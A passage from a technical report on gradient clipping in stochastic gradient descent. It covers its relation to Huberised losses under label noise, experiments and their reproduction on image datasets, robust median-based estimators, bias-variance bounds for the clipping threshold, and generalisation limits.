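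Like the Huber loss, clipping slows an overparameterised model's fit to a bad example but does not prevent it. With a learning rate of 0.01, an input of length 1 and c = 5, each visit to an example moves its prediction by at most 0.05. If the other examples do not interfere, reducing a residual from 1,000 to 1 takes about 20,000 visits with clipping and about 690 without it.

### Why a linear loss does not protect against wrong labels

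Symmetric label noise means every label has the same chance of being wrong, with all the wrong classes equally likely. Menon and colleagues studied how this noise affects training with "Huberised" losses, whose slope is capped at τ. If all inputs have the same norm R, clipping a linear classifier's gradient at c is equivalent to Huberising its loss with τ = c/R.

Huberising does little harm when the labels are correct. The best possible predictor under the Huberised loss still picks the more likely class, although with the logistic loss and τ below 1/2, its scores no longer determine the class probabilities. Huberising also helps little when labels are wrong, because the logistic loss is already almost linear for badly misclassified examples and its slope never exceeds 1 in size. For a wrongly labelled example far from the decision boundary, the slope is close to 1 in size before Huberising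 and a constant τ after it.

Their Proposition 4 shows how bad this can get. For any τ and any loss in a broad convex family, there is a distribution that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which the best linear classifier under the Huberised loss does no better than guessing once the labels are noisy. The proof relies on a construction by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio. One version has three positive points:

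| Point | Probability |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/8 |
| (1/24, 5/24) | 1/8 |
| (1/24, −1/24) | 1/4 |

Each point has a negative mirror image across the origin, with the same probability. The weights (1, 0) classify all six points correctly.

If 20% of the labels flip, minimising the expected logistic loss gives weights of about (1.60, 3.16). The score at (1/24, −1/24) is then (1.60 − 3.16)/24, which is negative, so the classifier gets this point and its mirror image wrong. Together they hold half the probability, so accuracy is 50%. These errors occur because a large first weight would give every flipped label at (1, 0) a very large loss, which keeps the first weight small. Increasing the second weight then reduces the loss most at (1/24, 5/24), but it also puts (1/24, −1/24) on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Huberising with τ = 0.27 gives weights of about (3.0, 7.8) and the same mistakes.

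Menon and colleagues point out that this is a worst case, and that the harm may be much smaller with real data and nonlinear models. The proposition rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that clipping fails on typical data.

Another of their synthetic tests makes clipping look worse than it is. It has 10,000 one-dimensional examples, with inputs centred on 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, plus 50 outliers about 200 units out on the wrong side. Under the Huberised loss, the outliers reduce the best slope to zero. With τ = 0.1 and a slope of zero, they contribute 50 × 200 × 0.1 = 1,000 to the gradient, which cancels the 10,000 × 1 × 0.1 = 1,000 from the other examples. Per-sample clipping at 0.1 would limit the outliers' contribution to 50 × 0.1 = 5, against about 680 from the other examples. The two methods differ here because the inputs have very different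 lengths, so the test shows a weakness of the Huberised loss that clipping does not share.

### Partial Huberisation

Menon and colleagues' remedy is to cap a different part of the gradient. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. Its slope with respect to p has size 1/p. Capping that slope at τ > 1 gives the partially Huberised loss:

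$$\ell_\tau(p)=\begin{cases} -\tau p+\log\tau+1 & \text{if } p\le 1/\tau\\ -\log p & \text{if } p>1/\tau\end{cases}$$

This loss never exceeds 1 + log τ. The model computes p from a score, and p barely changes with the score when p is close to zero. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the score has size 1 − p, while the slope of this loss has size τp(1 − p) in the linear part. For a label with p = 0.001 and τ = 10, the slope falls from 0.999 to about 0.01. A label to which the model gives a very low probability therefore has almost no effect on the gradient, whereas its effect stays constant under a Huberised loss. In a linear model, the gradient with respect to the weights also shrinks to zero as an input grows in a direction that changes the score.

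The guarantee comes from a formula for the risk under noise. With two classes and a flip probability ρ, a classifier's expected loss on noisy labels is

$$R_\rho(f) = (1-2\rho)\,R(f) + \rho\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\tau(p)+\ell_\tau(1-p)\big]$$

where R(f) is its expected loss on clean labels. If the sum in the last term were constant, noise would not change which classifier is best. The sum is constant for the linear loss 1 − p. For cross-entropy and its Huberised version, it grows without limit as the classifier becomes more confident. For the partially Huberised loss with τ = 2, it stays between 1.39 and 1.69.

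The classifier that is best for clean labels therefore has an excess risk of at most 0.31ρ on noisy data, or 0.12 when 40% of labels flip. Menon and colleagues' Proposition 7 states this kind of bound with an unspecified constant. Rearranging the formula also shows that the classifier that is best for noisy labels has an excess risk of at most 0.31ρ/(1 − 2ρ) on clean data, or 0.61 at 40% noise. For τ = 10 this second bound is 3.8, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 3.3.

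These bounds apply to the minimiser of the expected loss. An overparameterised network can still fit every wrong label, although partial Huberisation slows this by weakening the gradients from implausible labels.

### Experiments with wrong image labels

Menon and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets after corrupting up to 60% of the training labels, and measured accuracy on clean test labels. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST's handwritten digits and the much larger ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They compared plain cross-entropy, cross-entropy with batch clipping at 0.1, partially Huberised cross-entropy, and other robust losses.

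Mizrahi, Yüksel and Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, rebuilt all the experiments from scratch. These are the test accuracies, in percent, with 60% of the labels wrong:

| Dataset | Experiment | Cross-entropy | With clipping | Partially Huberised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 91.1 | 88.9 | 97.6 |
| MNIST | Reproduction | 98.0 | 94.7 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 40.6 | 44.2 | 72.2 |
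| CIFAR-10 | Reproduction | 44.0 | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 11.4 | 9.0 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Reproduction | 26.7 | 12.9 | 24.3 |

In the reproduction, the partially Huberised loss did about as well as in the original study on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and better on CIFAR-100, but the baselines improved more. With the original settings, plain cross-entropy slightly outperformed the partially Huberised loss on MNIST and CIFAR-100, so the Huberised loss kept its advantage only on CIFAR-10.

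Mizrahi and colleagues think a larger version of ResNet-50 probably explains the higher accuracies on CIFAR. The original team told them that the paper had overstated the weight decay by a factor of ten and misreported τ in the synthetic tests. Changing the random seed for the label noise made little difference.

The poor CIFAR-100 result seems to come from the choice of τ. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.01. At τ = 10, every example therefore starts in the linear part of the loss, with a slope of about 0.1 instead of 0.99, so the network is slow to learn even the correct labels. Mizrahi and colleagues added a run with τ = 50, which beat plain cross-entropy by 65.9% to 62.2% at 20% noise and roughly tied with it at 60% noise.

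In the reproduction, clipping raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% label noise by almost 24 points, far more than in the original. It lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 89.3% on clean CIFAR-10 and from 75.4% to 23.5% on clean CIFAR-100. A threshold of 0.1 allows only small steps, so training may have ended before the CIFAR-10 network could fit many of the wrong labels, and before the CIFAR-100 network could fit the correct ones. If so, clipping acted much like early stopping.

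The reproduction also reran the six-point construction, with a little Gaussian spread around each point. At 20% noise, classifiers trained with the logistic and Huberised losses did no better than chance, while those trained with the partially Huberised loss always classified perfectly. At the 45% noise stated in the original paper, the results did not match the published figure exactly, but the partially Huberised loss still performed best.

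### Adapting the threshold during training

The gradients from correct and wrong labels change as the network learns, so a τ that suits one stage of training may not suit another. In *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore choose a new τ at every step. Despite its name, their method caps the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted probability, so it is an adaptive form of partial Huberisation.

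The method fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the examples' cross-entropy losses and treats the group with the lower mean as correctly labelled. It then finds the cap τ at which the average capped slope in the other group is a chosen multiple of the average in the correct group. For example, suppose correct labels have p = 0.5 and wrong ones have p = 0.01. Their slopes are 2 and 100, a ratio of 50. Capping at 10 lowers the ratio to 5, and capping at 4 lowers it to 2. A very low cap would make the ratio 1, but it would also weaken the gradients the network needs to learn from correct labels.

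Ye and colleagues compared the adaptive threshold with a fixed one. These are some of their test accuracies, in percent:

| Data | Cross-entropy | Fixed τ | Adaptive τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric noise | 51.6 | 84.6 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric noise | 36.0 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric noise | 76.2 | 59.0 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10, human labelling errors | 64.4 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
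| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric noise | 49.6 | 48.9 | 67.6 |
| WebVision, images labelled by search query | 68.5 | 65.4 | 70.3 |

Adapting τ gained little on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, where the fixed threshold already worked well. It gained over 20 points with asymmetric noise, where some wrong classes are more likely than others and the fixed threshold did worse than plain cross-entropy.

They also bound the excess risk on clean data by log τ / (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) for K classes and a symmetric noise rate η. For ten classes and τ = 2, the bound is 0.89 at 20% noise. At 60% noise it is 2.08, which exceeds the loss's maximum of 1.69, so the bound does not explain the good results under heavy noise. The method also depends on wrong labels having larger losses than correct ones. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, its loss is small and the mixture can no longer separate it from correct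 labels.

All these experiments use class labels, so none of them tests a numerical target that is off by 1,000.

### Clipping before or after averaging

With per-sample clipping, the equivalence for linear models also holds for batches, because the update is an average of gradients of Huber losses. It does not hold with batch clipping, where the factor that shrinks an example's gradient depends on the other examples in the batch. As Menon and colleagues note, this means that no change to the loss of individual examples can reproduce batch clipping.

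The order of clipping and averaging also affects the direction of the update. Suppose that 99 examples have gradients of length 1 along one axis, and one has a gradient of length 1,000 along a perpendicular axis. The average is (0.99, 10). Batch clipping at 1 shortens this to about (0.10, 0.995) but leaves it 84 degrees away from the other 99 gradients. Per-sample clipping at 1 gives an average of (0.99, 0.01), which is 0.6 degrees away from them, and moves the weights ten times as far along the first axis.

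Smaller batches reduce the damage. If the same 100 examples form ten batches of ten, nine batches each contribute a step of length 1 in the majority's direction. The batch with the bad example has an average gradient of (0.9, 100), which batch clipping reduces to about (0.01, 1). If the gradients stay the same, the ten steps add up to about (9.01, 1), which is about 6 degrees from the majority's direction. With batches of one, batch clipping and per-sample clipping are the same.

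Batch clipping therefore limits how far a bad example can move the weights in one step, but that example can still determine the direction, and the good examples in its batch then lose most of their effect. This happens at every step if every batch contains an extreme example, which is likely when batches are large and the data are heavy-tailed. The image experiments used batches of 32 to 128, so their clipping results do not show what per-sample clipping would do.

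### Where the equivalence fails in deep networks

For a network with output f(w, x) and squared loss, the gradient on one example is r J(w, x), where r is the residual and the Jacobian J is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. With clipping threshold c, clipping begins when |r| exceeds c/‖J(w, x)‖. In a linear model J is x, so the residual at which clipping begins is fixed for each example, but in a deep network J depends on the weights, so that residual changes during training.

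Even a network with two weights shows the problem. Let f = w₁w₂x with x = 1, so that J = (w₂, w₁). With c = 5, clipping begins at a residual of 3.5 when both weights are 1, and at 0.35 when both are 10. For a large positive residual, the clipped gradient is

$$F = \frac{c}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\,(w_2,\,w_1)$$

If F were the gradient of some loss, the derivative of its first component with respect to w₂ would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to w₁. But these derivatives are c w₁²/‖w‖³ and c w₂²/‖w‖³, which differ unless the two weights have the same size. Training this network with clipped gradients is therefore not equivalent to training it without clipping on any fixed loss, even with one example at a time.

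Capping only the slope of the loss with respect to the output corresponds to a Huberised loss in any network, because the cap does not apply to J. This bounds the residual's contribution, but a large J can still produce a huge gradient. Per-sample clipping bounds the product of this slope and J. In plain SGD with learning rate η and batch size B, one example's own gradient can then move the weights by at most ηc/B per visit, whatever the architecture. The limit on its total contribution grows with the number of visits.

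### Clipping compared with robust gradient estimators

A gradient is an average over examples, so one can also replace that average with a robust estimate. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) does this with a version of median-of-means for vectors. The method splits the examples into blocks, averages the gradients in each block, and takes the geometric median of these averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. For a failure probability of 5%, it uses eleven blocks.

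If Σ is the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, the error of this estimate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$11\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\log(1.4/\delta)}{n}}$$

With tr(Σ) = 1, n = 10,000 and a failure probability of one in a million, this bound is 0.41, while Chebyshev's inequality gives 10 for the ordinary average. At a failure probability of one in a thousand, the two bounds are about equal because the first has a large constant.

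Prasad and colleagues also proved that gradient descent with these estimates converges close to the true parameters. For linear regression, they assume noise with finite variance and inputs with bounded fourth moments. In simulations with 128 inputs and Pareto noise, the method had a smaller parameter error than least squares, ridge regression and several robust competitors, and its advantage shrank as the tails became lighter. However, the proof also requires an expected loss that curves upwards in every direction and a fresh set of examples for each step. The simulations always had at least four times as many examples as parameters, so no model could interpolate.

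In an interpolating model, per-sample clipping can fit an example that the geometric median leaves unfitted. Suppose a network has fitted 99 of 100 examples exactly, and the last still has a residual of 1,000. The 99 fitted examples have zero gradients, so at least ten of the eleven block averages are zero. Their geometric median is then zero, and training stops. With per-sample clipping, the average gradient still has length c/100 in the direction of the last example's gradient, so training continues and fits that example.

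Clipping is nonetheless related to the median. Schaipp, Garrigos and colleagues (2024), in *SGD with Clipping is Secretly Estimating the Median Gradient*, start from a running estimate m of the geometric median of the gradients. When a new gradient g arrives, their method moves m towards g by a distance of at most τ:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \mathrm{clip}(g_t - m_t,\ \tau)$$

If we reset m to zero before every step, the update becomes clip(gₜ, τ), which is ordinary clipping. Ordinary clipping is therefore a single step from zero towards the median. The resulting estimate can be much too short. For example, if the true gradient has length 10 and τ = 1, the estimate has length 1.

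If the clipping threshold c is smaller than the norm of every per-example gradient, per-sample clipping rescales each gradient to length c. Training then settles where the rescaled gradients sum to zero, which is exactly the condition for zero to be the geometric median of the original gradients. Heavily clipped training therefore settles at weights where the geometric median of the gradients is zero, rather than where their mean is zero, as in unclipped training.

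Schaipp and colleagues tested several methods on a simple quadratic problem whose gradient noise had infinite variance. Taking the median of five gradients at each step gave the lowest loss, while averaging the five did not converge. The running estimate reached a much lower loss than ordinary clipping. The differences were smaller on language tasks. There, the running estimate improved on SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients, on two of three tasks, but did worse than ordinary clipping on one of them. Their convergence proof for infinite-variance noise covers the median method but does not cover ordinary clipping.

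That proof also assumes symmetric noise, as do the proofs for related methods. *Breaking the Heavy-Tailed Noise Barrier in Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2023) shows that SGD that clips a coordinate-wise median of gradients converges even when symmetric noise has heavier tails than the Cauchy distribution. *Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise* (2026) replaces clipping with the medoid, the block gradient closest overall to the others, and shows that with enough blocks the medoid's noise has finite variance even when the noise in individual gradients has infinite variance. Asymmetric noise biases these methods, as it does a Huber loss with a fixed threshold, because the median gradient can be zero at weights that do not minimise the expected loss.

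## How the clipping threshold trades bias against rare large errors

Clipping limits extreme gradients but adds bias, because the average of the clipped gradients usually differs from the true average gradient. Raising the threshold reduces this bias but lets more noise through. Most of the theory of clipping relies on two short inequalities that bound these effects.

### The two inequalities

Let g be a random gradient for which the average of ‖g‖^p is at most M^p, for some p between 1 and 2. Clipping at c changes its length to min(‖g‖, c). The square of this length is the product of min(‖g‖, c)^(2−p), which is at most c^(2−p), and min(‖g‖, c)^p, which is at most ‖g‖^p. Taking averages gives the first inequality:

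$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{clip}(g,c)\|^2 \;\le\; M^p\, c^{\,2-p}$$

For the bias, clipping removes a length of ‖g‖ − c from each gradient longer than c and leaves the others alone. The removed length is less than ‖g‖, which is at most ‖g‖^p / c^(p−1) whenever ‖g‖ exceeds c. Taking averages again gives the second inequality:

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{clip}(g,c)-\mathbb{E}\,g\big\| \;\le\; M^p\, c^{\,1-p}$$

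For p below 2, raising c loosens the first bound and tightens the second.

Nekrasova and colleagues prove bounds that depend on the p-th moment of the noise instead of that of the whole gradient, with extra constants of at most 1.5, provided the true gradient's norm is at most c/2. They also show that it is enough for the noise to exceed any size u with probability at most (σ/u)^p, which is a weaker condition. For p below 2, the bounds then have the same powers of c but larger constants.

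The weaker condition suits power laws. For example, the variable X from the start of the report, which exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), satisfies it at p = 1.5 even though its moment of that order is infinite. Clipping X at c lowers its mean from 3 to 3 − 2/√c and makes its mean square 4√c − 3. Raising c from 100 to 10,000 therefore reduces the bias from 0.2 to 0.02 but increases the mean square from 37 to 397.

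### Balancing them

Averaging N independent clipped gradients leaves the bias unchanged but divides the random error by √N. The random error is then at most about √(M^p c^(2−p)/N). This equals the bias bound when

$$c = M\,N^{1/p}, \qquad \text{where both are}\quad M\,N^{-(p-1)/p}$$

With a thousand draws of X, c = 100 gives a bias of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.17. With a million draws, c = 10,000 reduces both to 0.02. A thousand times as much data therefore reduces the error tenfold, but only if the threshold rises with the amount of data.

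The same balance works for SGD, where each gradient comes from different weights. Nekrasova and colleagues studied clipped SGD on smooth convex problems, starting at distance R from the minimum. With a tuned threshold and learning rate, the excess loss after K steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of order

$$\sigma R\left(\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{K}\right)^{(p-1)/p}$$

plus terms that shrink faster. No algorithm that sees K random gradients can achieve a better power of K. For noise like X, the exponent is 1/3, whereas an analysis based on the finite moment of order 1.4 would give only 0.29. The noise may also grow with the true gradient, which adds an error term that shrinks with twice the exponent. But the tuning depends on p, σ, R and the number of steps, and engineers rarely know the first three.

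### What clipping does for confidence

Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, compared SGD with and without clipping when p is at least 2, so that the noise has finite variance. Both methods return the average of the weights over all steps, which theorists call Polyak–Ruppert averaging. Most of the comparison comes down to how far the average of N noise terms can stray from zero. Without clipping and for p above 2, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

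$$C\sigma_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; C_p\,\sigma_p\,\delta^{-1/p}\,N^{-(1-1/p)}$$

Here σ₂ bounds the standard deviation of the noise, σ_p bounds the p-th root of its p-th moment, and C and C_p are constants. The first term is what Gaussian noise would give, and the second allows for a single very large draw.

With clipping at c, the second term becomes

$$C\,c\,\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{N} \;+\; \frac{M^p}{c^{\,p-1}}$$

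The last part is the bias described earlier. The other part depends on δ only through a logarithm, because no single clipped draw can move the average much. A large error would need many draws to deviate in the same direction, which is exponentially unlikely. Setting c = M(N/log(4/δ))^(1/p) makes both parts of order M(log(4/δ)/N)^(1−1/p).

When only the variance is finite, p = 2 and both methods have errors of order 1/√N. For a failure probability of δ = 0.001, this error is multiplied by 1/√0.001, or about 32, without clipping and by √log(4,000), or about 2.9, with clipping. Ignoring constants, unclipped SGD would need about 120 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

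The factor of 32 reflects errors that can actually occur, not a weakness of the proof. Suppose the noise is 3,162 with probability one in ten million and otherwise a tiny negative value that makes its mean zero, so its variance is about 1. About one in a thousand samples of 10,000 draws contains the large value, and the average of such a sample is off by 0.32. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, about one sample in a thousand has an error above 0.033. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the same argument applies exactly to SGD on the function x²/2 with a learning rate of 1. Each step sets x to minus the latest noise value, so the averaged output is minus the average noise. The argument does not apply to median-of-means or to combining several independent runs, so clipping is only one of several remedies.

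The advantage shrinks when higher moments are finite. These are the factors in the rare-error term for δ = 0.001, without constants or moment sizes:

| Finite moments p | Without clipping, δ^(−1/p) | With tuned clipping, log(4/δ)^(1−1/p) | Power of N in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.6 | 2.9 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 4.1 | −2/3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.9 | −3/4 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 5.8 | −5/6 |

The table also makes clipping look better than it is, because the bound for clipping uses the moment of the whole gradient, signal as well as noise. That moment can be much larger than the noise moment when the weights are far from the minimum.

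For p above 2, the rare-error term also shrinks faster than the Gaussian term, which clipping does not improve. Suppose the noise is +100 or −100 once in 10,000 draws and zero otherwise, so that σ₂ = 1 and σ₄ = 10. If δ = 0.001, then ignoring constants, the rare-error term without clipping falls below the Gaussian term at about 145,000 examples, after which clipping improves only the smaller term in the bound.

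### What a fixed threshold costs

In practice, engineers often choose one threshold and keep it throughout training. For a long run, this can increase the variance of the result even when it causes no bias. Suvorikova and colleagues consider a quadratic loss with curvature h, whose gradient at x is hx plus symmetric noise ξ. After N steps, the variance of the averaged weight is about 1/N times

$$V_c=\frac{\mathbb{E}\min\{\xi^2,c^2\}}{h^2\;\mathbb{P}(|\xi|<c)^2}$$

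The numerator is the variance of the clipped noise. The denominator reflects a weaker pull towards the minimum, because only the unclipped gradients respond to small changes in x. A gradient that exceeds the threshold has length c whether x is slightly too high or too low.

With Gaussian noise of variance 1, clipping at any finite threshold c raises the variance of the result, by 11% at c = 1 and by 1% at c = 2. With heavier tails, clipping can reduce the variance. For Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom, which has variance 3, clipping at c = 1 reduces the variance of the result by about 49%, and the reduction approaches 38% as c goes to zero.

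Marshall, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *To Clip or not to Clip*, reached the same criterion by a different route. They studied linear regression with many Gaussian inputs, squared loss and each example used only once. In high dimensions the inputs all have nearly the same length, so clipping the gradient is almost the same as clipping the residual. The training curve then follows a differential equation in which clipping appears through two factors:

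- μ, the factor by which clipping shrinks the average step towards the solution. With Gaussian inputs it equals the share of residuals below the threshold.
- ν, the factor by which clipping shrinks the mean square of the residual.

Clipping helps when μ²/ν is greater than 1. At the solution, where the residual is pure noise, ν/μ² equals the ratio of V_c to its unclipped value.

If μ²/ν exceeds 1 at some point in training, clipping with a suitable threshold and learning rate outperforms unclipped SGD, even at its best learning rates. Otherwise, unclipped SGD with a smaller learning rate does at least as well. Marshall and colleagues prove that the ratio never exceeds 1 with Gaussian inputs and noise, and their calculations show the same for uniform noise.

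Clipping can help greatly when a few examples have very large errors. Suppose 99% of the targets are exact, 1% are off by +1,000 or −1,000, and the model's own prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 3 on the residual, μ is 0.987 and ν is about 0.0001, so μ²/ν is about 9,000. If the inputs are uncorrelated and both methods use their best learning rates, clipped SGD reduces the excess risk about 9,000 times as fast as unclipped SGD at that moment. Clipping helps here even though the noise is bounded and all its moments are finite, because the bad residuals are much larger than the ordinary ones.

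In simulations with the same type of noise, where 20% of the targets were wrong, clipped SGD learned faster than unclipped SGD and reached a lower risk. Keeping the threshold proportional to the current root-mean-square residual worked almost as well as the best threshold schedule. But a threshold just below the size of the bad residuals can make training less stable, because it barely shrinks their gradients but stops them from responding to the weights. When the noise has infinite variance, as Cauchy noise does, clipped SGD converges in this setting but unclipped SGD does not.

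### Bias that more training cannot remove

With asymmetric noise, a fixed threshold moves the point that training approaches, much as a fixed Huber threshold does. Suvorikova and colleagues work this out for the loss x²/2 and noise that equals a with probability q and a smaller negative value otherwise, with mean zero. If c lies between the two sizes, clipped SGD converges to

$$x_c=\frac{q\,(a-c)}{1-q}$$

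instead of zero. With the asymmetric noise from the earlier Huber example and c = 5, the error has the same size as there, 0.996, and no amount of further training reduces it.

Nekrasova and colleagues proved that some error of this kind is unavoidable for every fixed threshold. For any c, there is a smooth convex problem on which the expected excess loss of clipped SGD never falls below a constant times

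$$R\,\min\left\{\sigma,\ \frac{\sigma^p}{c^{\,p-1}}\right\}$$

as long as this is below the natural scale of the loss, which is R² times the curvature limit. This holds for any learning rates fixed in advance, and for averages of the weights as well as the final weights. In the proof, the loss slopes so gently that the clipping bias outweighs the slope, so the average step points away from the minimum everywhere. Longer training then makes the expected error worse.

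For large enough thresholds, they also prove an upper bound with the same dependence on c, apart from terms that vanish as training continues. At p = 1.5, halving this error floor requires a threshold four times as high. The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 50,000, so the bounds show how the floor scales with c but not its size in a given problem.

The floor appears in a simulation with the loss x²/2, asymmetric noise with a tail index of 1.5, and 1,024 runs per setting, each of up to a million steps. With the threshold c fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 4, the error levelled off, at lower values for higher thresholds. The average clipped gradient is zero where the excess loss is about 0.0002 for c = 0.1 and about 0.000008 for c = 4. When the threshold rose with the planned length of the run, the error kept falling.

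Suvorikova and colleagues give a range of growth rates for the threshold that avoid both the bias and the extra variance in the long run. If the noise has p finite moments, with p above 2, the threshold can grow like N^β, where N is the number of steps and β is between 1/(2(p−1)) and 1/2. With p = 4 and a million steps, this allows thresholds from about 10 to 1,000, up to constants. The proof covers an idealised method that clips only the noise, which real training cannot separate from the signal.

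### An experiment where clipping helped and then hurt

Suvorikova and colleagues tested a fixed threshold on a click-prediction task. They trained on 12.4 million records of items that a recommendation system had shown to users, but the goal was to predict clicks under a system that picks among 80 items at random. Each record was therefore weighted by its item's probability under random choice divided by its probability under the original system. The largest weight, 12,500, went to items that the original system showed with probability one in a million. The largest 0.1% of gradients accounted for 99.6% of the total squared gradient length.

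They chose a threshold of 5 on separate runs of 2.1 million steps, then kept it fixed. They measured the excess error on 1.4 million records from a system that chose at random, and compared the 95th percentile over 512 runs. The clipped runs had 0.63 times the error of the unclipped ones at 2.1 million steps, 0.79 times at 4.2 million and 1.89 times at 33.6 million. The curves crossed before 8.4 million steps. Clipping reduced the random error that dominated the shorter runs, but most of the error left in the longer runs was bias from clipping.

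The threshold also mattered when the run length was fixed. At 4.2 million steps, a threshold of 10 gave a ratio of 0.67, very low thresholds did much worse than no clipping, and very high ones made no difference. The model had only 36 parameters, one for each combination of display position and item category, so it could not interpolate. Every target was 0 or 1, so the extreme gradients came from the weights rather than from wrong targets.

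### The case for doing without clipping

Fatkhullin and colleagues obtain their average-case rate for plain SGD by tracking the average of the p-th power of the distance to the minimum, which stays finite even when the gradient variance is infinite. For convex problems on a bounded region, plain SGD needs on the order of ε^(−p/(p−1)) steps to reach an expected excess loss of ε, the same order as clipped SGD.

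For strongly convex problems, whose loss curves upwards at least as much as a fixed quadratic, the learning rate for plain SGD doesn't have to depend on p. It can be set to 2/(ht) at step t, where h is the minimum curvature. Clipped SGD needs a threshold schedule that depends on p to get the same convergence rate. However, the guarantee for plain SGD is slightly weaker, because it bounds the average of the excess loss raised to the power p/2.

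But an average over many runs is a poor guide to the worst of them. Fatkhullin and colleagues also prove that, for any method whose output is a fixed linear combination of the gradients it receives, the error exceeded with probability δ grows almost like δ^(−1/p) as δ shrinks. Plain SGD and standard momentum methods are in this class. For p = 1.5 and δ = 0.001, the factor is almost 100, while the corresponding factor for tuned clipping, log(4/δ)^(1/3), is about 2. The lower bound does not apply to clipping because the weight clipping gives each gradient depends on the gradient's size.

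Plain SGD is also slower on non-convex problems, which include neural network training. On smooth problems, it takes on the order of ε^(−2p/(p−1)) steps to find a point where the gradient has length ε, and Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that no non-increasing learning-rate schedule improves this rate. Clipped SGD takes on the order of ε^(−(3p−2)/(p−1)) steps. For p = 1.5, reducing the gradient tenfold takes a million times as many steps without clipping and 100,000 times as many with it. At p = 2, the rates are equal.

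Normalised SGD is a better argument against clipping. It rescales every gradient to the same length, so there is no threshold to choose, although momentum and batch size need tuning instead. With large batches or momentum, it matches the non-convex rate of clipped SGD, and its guarantees depend on the failure probability δ only through powers of log(1/δ). These results show that a clipping threshold is unnecessary. They don't show that plain SGD is enough, because normalisation also limits the influence of extreme gradients.

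### When the model can fit every example

All the bias results so far assume that gradients remain noisy at the solution. In an interpolating model, every example has zero gradient at an exact fit, so there is nothing left to clip. Lobanov and Koloskova use this to show that the clipping bias can vanish. They assume the strong growth condition, which requires that at all weights w

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(w)\|^2\;\le\;\rho\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2$$

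where g(w) is the gradient on a random example, ∇L(w) is the average gradient, and ρ is a constant of at least 1. When the average gradient is zero, every example's gradient must then be zero too.

Their theorem covers batch clipping with any threshold c, on non-convex problems where the curvature may grow with the gradient. The batch size B must satisfy

$$B\;\ge\;72\,(\rho-1)$$

With a small enough learning rate η, the smallest expected gradient length over N steps is at most √(18F₀/(ηN)) + 18F₀/(ηcN), where F₀ is the initial loss minus its minimum. Both terms go to zero as N grows, so there is no error floor. The batch condition keeps the root-mean-square noise in the batch gradient to at most about 12% of the average gradient's length, so clipping shortens the step but barely changes its average direction.

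One extreme error can make the batch condition severe, although Lobanov and Koloskova call it mild. Suppose a network has fitted 99 of 100 examples exactly and the last one has a gradient of length G. The average gradient then has length G/100, while the mean squared length is G²/100. This requires ρ to be at least 100 and B to be at least 7,128, far more than the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, all but one fitted exactly, the condition would require a batch of about 3.6 million. Smaller batches may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

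If noise of size σ remains at the solution, the bound gains two terms of order σ/√B and σ²/(cB), so larger batches lower the error floor but do not remove it. A similar result holds for normalised SGD even when the gradient noise has infinite variance, provided the noise shrinks along with the average gradient. The required batch size is then of order ρ^(1/(p−1)), or ρ² for p = 1.5.

These guarantees cover minimising the training loss, and bounds on unseen data need a separate argument. If one target is wrong by 1,000, an interpolating model reaches the minimum by fitting that error exactly. When the model is a single constant, clipping the gradients biases the solution to the squared-loss problem (1.05 instead of 10.99 in the earlier example), but this bias keeps the bad target from distorting the predictions for the 99 good examples. An interpolating model loses both the bias and the protection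 at the minimum, because the bad example no longer has a gradient to clip.

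## Generalisation bounds for clipped training

Clipping limits the length of each training step, so fitting an extreme target takes many steps, and a run that ends early enough cannot do it. The simplest generalisation bounds rely on this limit on step length. Clipping gives no protection once the network has fitted every example exactly.

### How far clipped steps can reach

A clipped gradient has length at most c, so one step moves the weights by at most ηc. After T steps, the triangle inequality gives

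$$\|w_T-w_0\|\;\le\;\eta\,c\,T$$

This holds for any data and any architecture. Without clipping, the limit is η times the sum of the gradient lengths, so one gradient of length 1,000 adds as much to it as 200 gradients of length 5.

Limiting how far the weights can move from their starting values limits the model's capacity. For a linear model whose inputs have length at most a, the functions within distance r of the starting weights have a Rademacher complexity of at most ar/√n, where n is the number of training examples. If η = 0.01, c = 5 and T = 1,000, then r = ηcT = 50, so with a million examples and inputs of length 1 the complexity is at most 0.05. In the earlier example with the same η and c, fitting a target of 1,000 took about 20,000 steps on that example. If training picks at random from 100 examples, only about one step in 100 uses that example, so fitting it takes around two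 million steps.

The limit depends only on the product ηcT. Halving the threshold and doubling the number of steps leaves it unchanged. For any threshold above zero, a long enough run can reach any weights. A clipping threshold therefore limits capacity only in combination with a learning rate and a stopping time.

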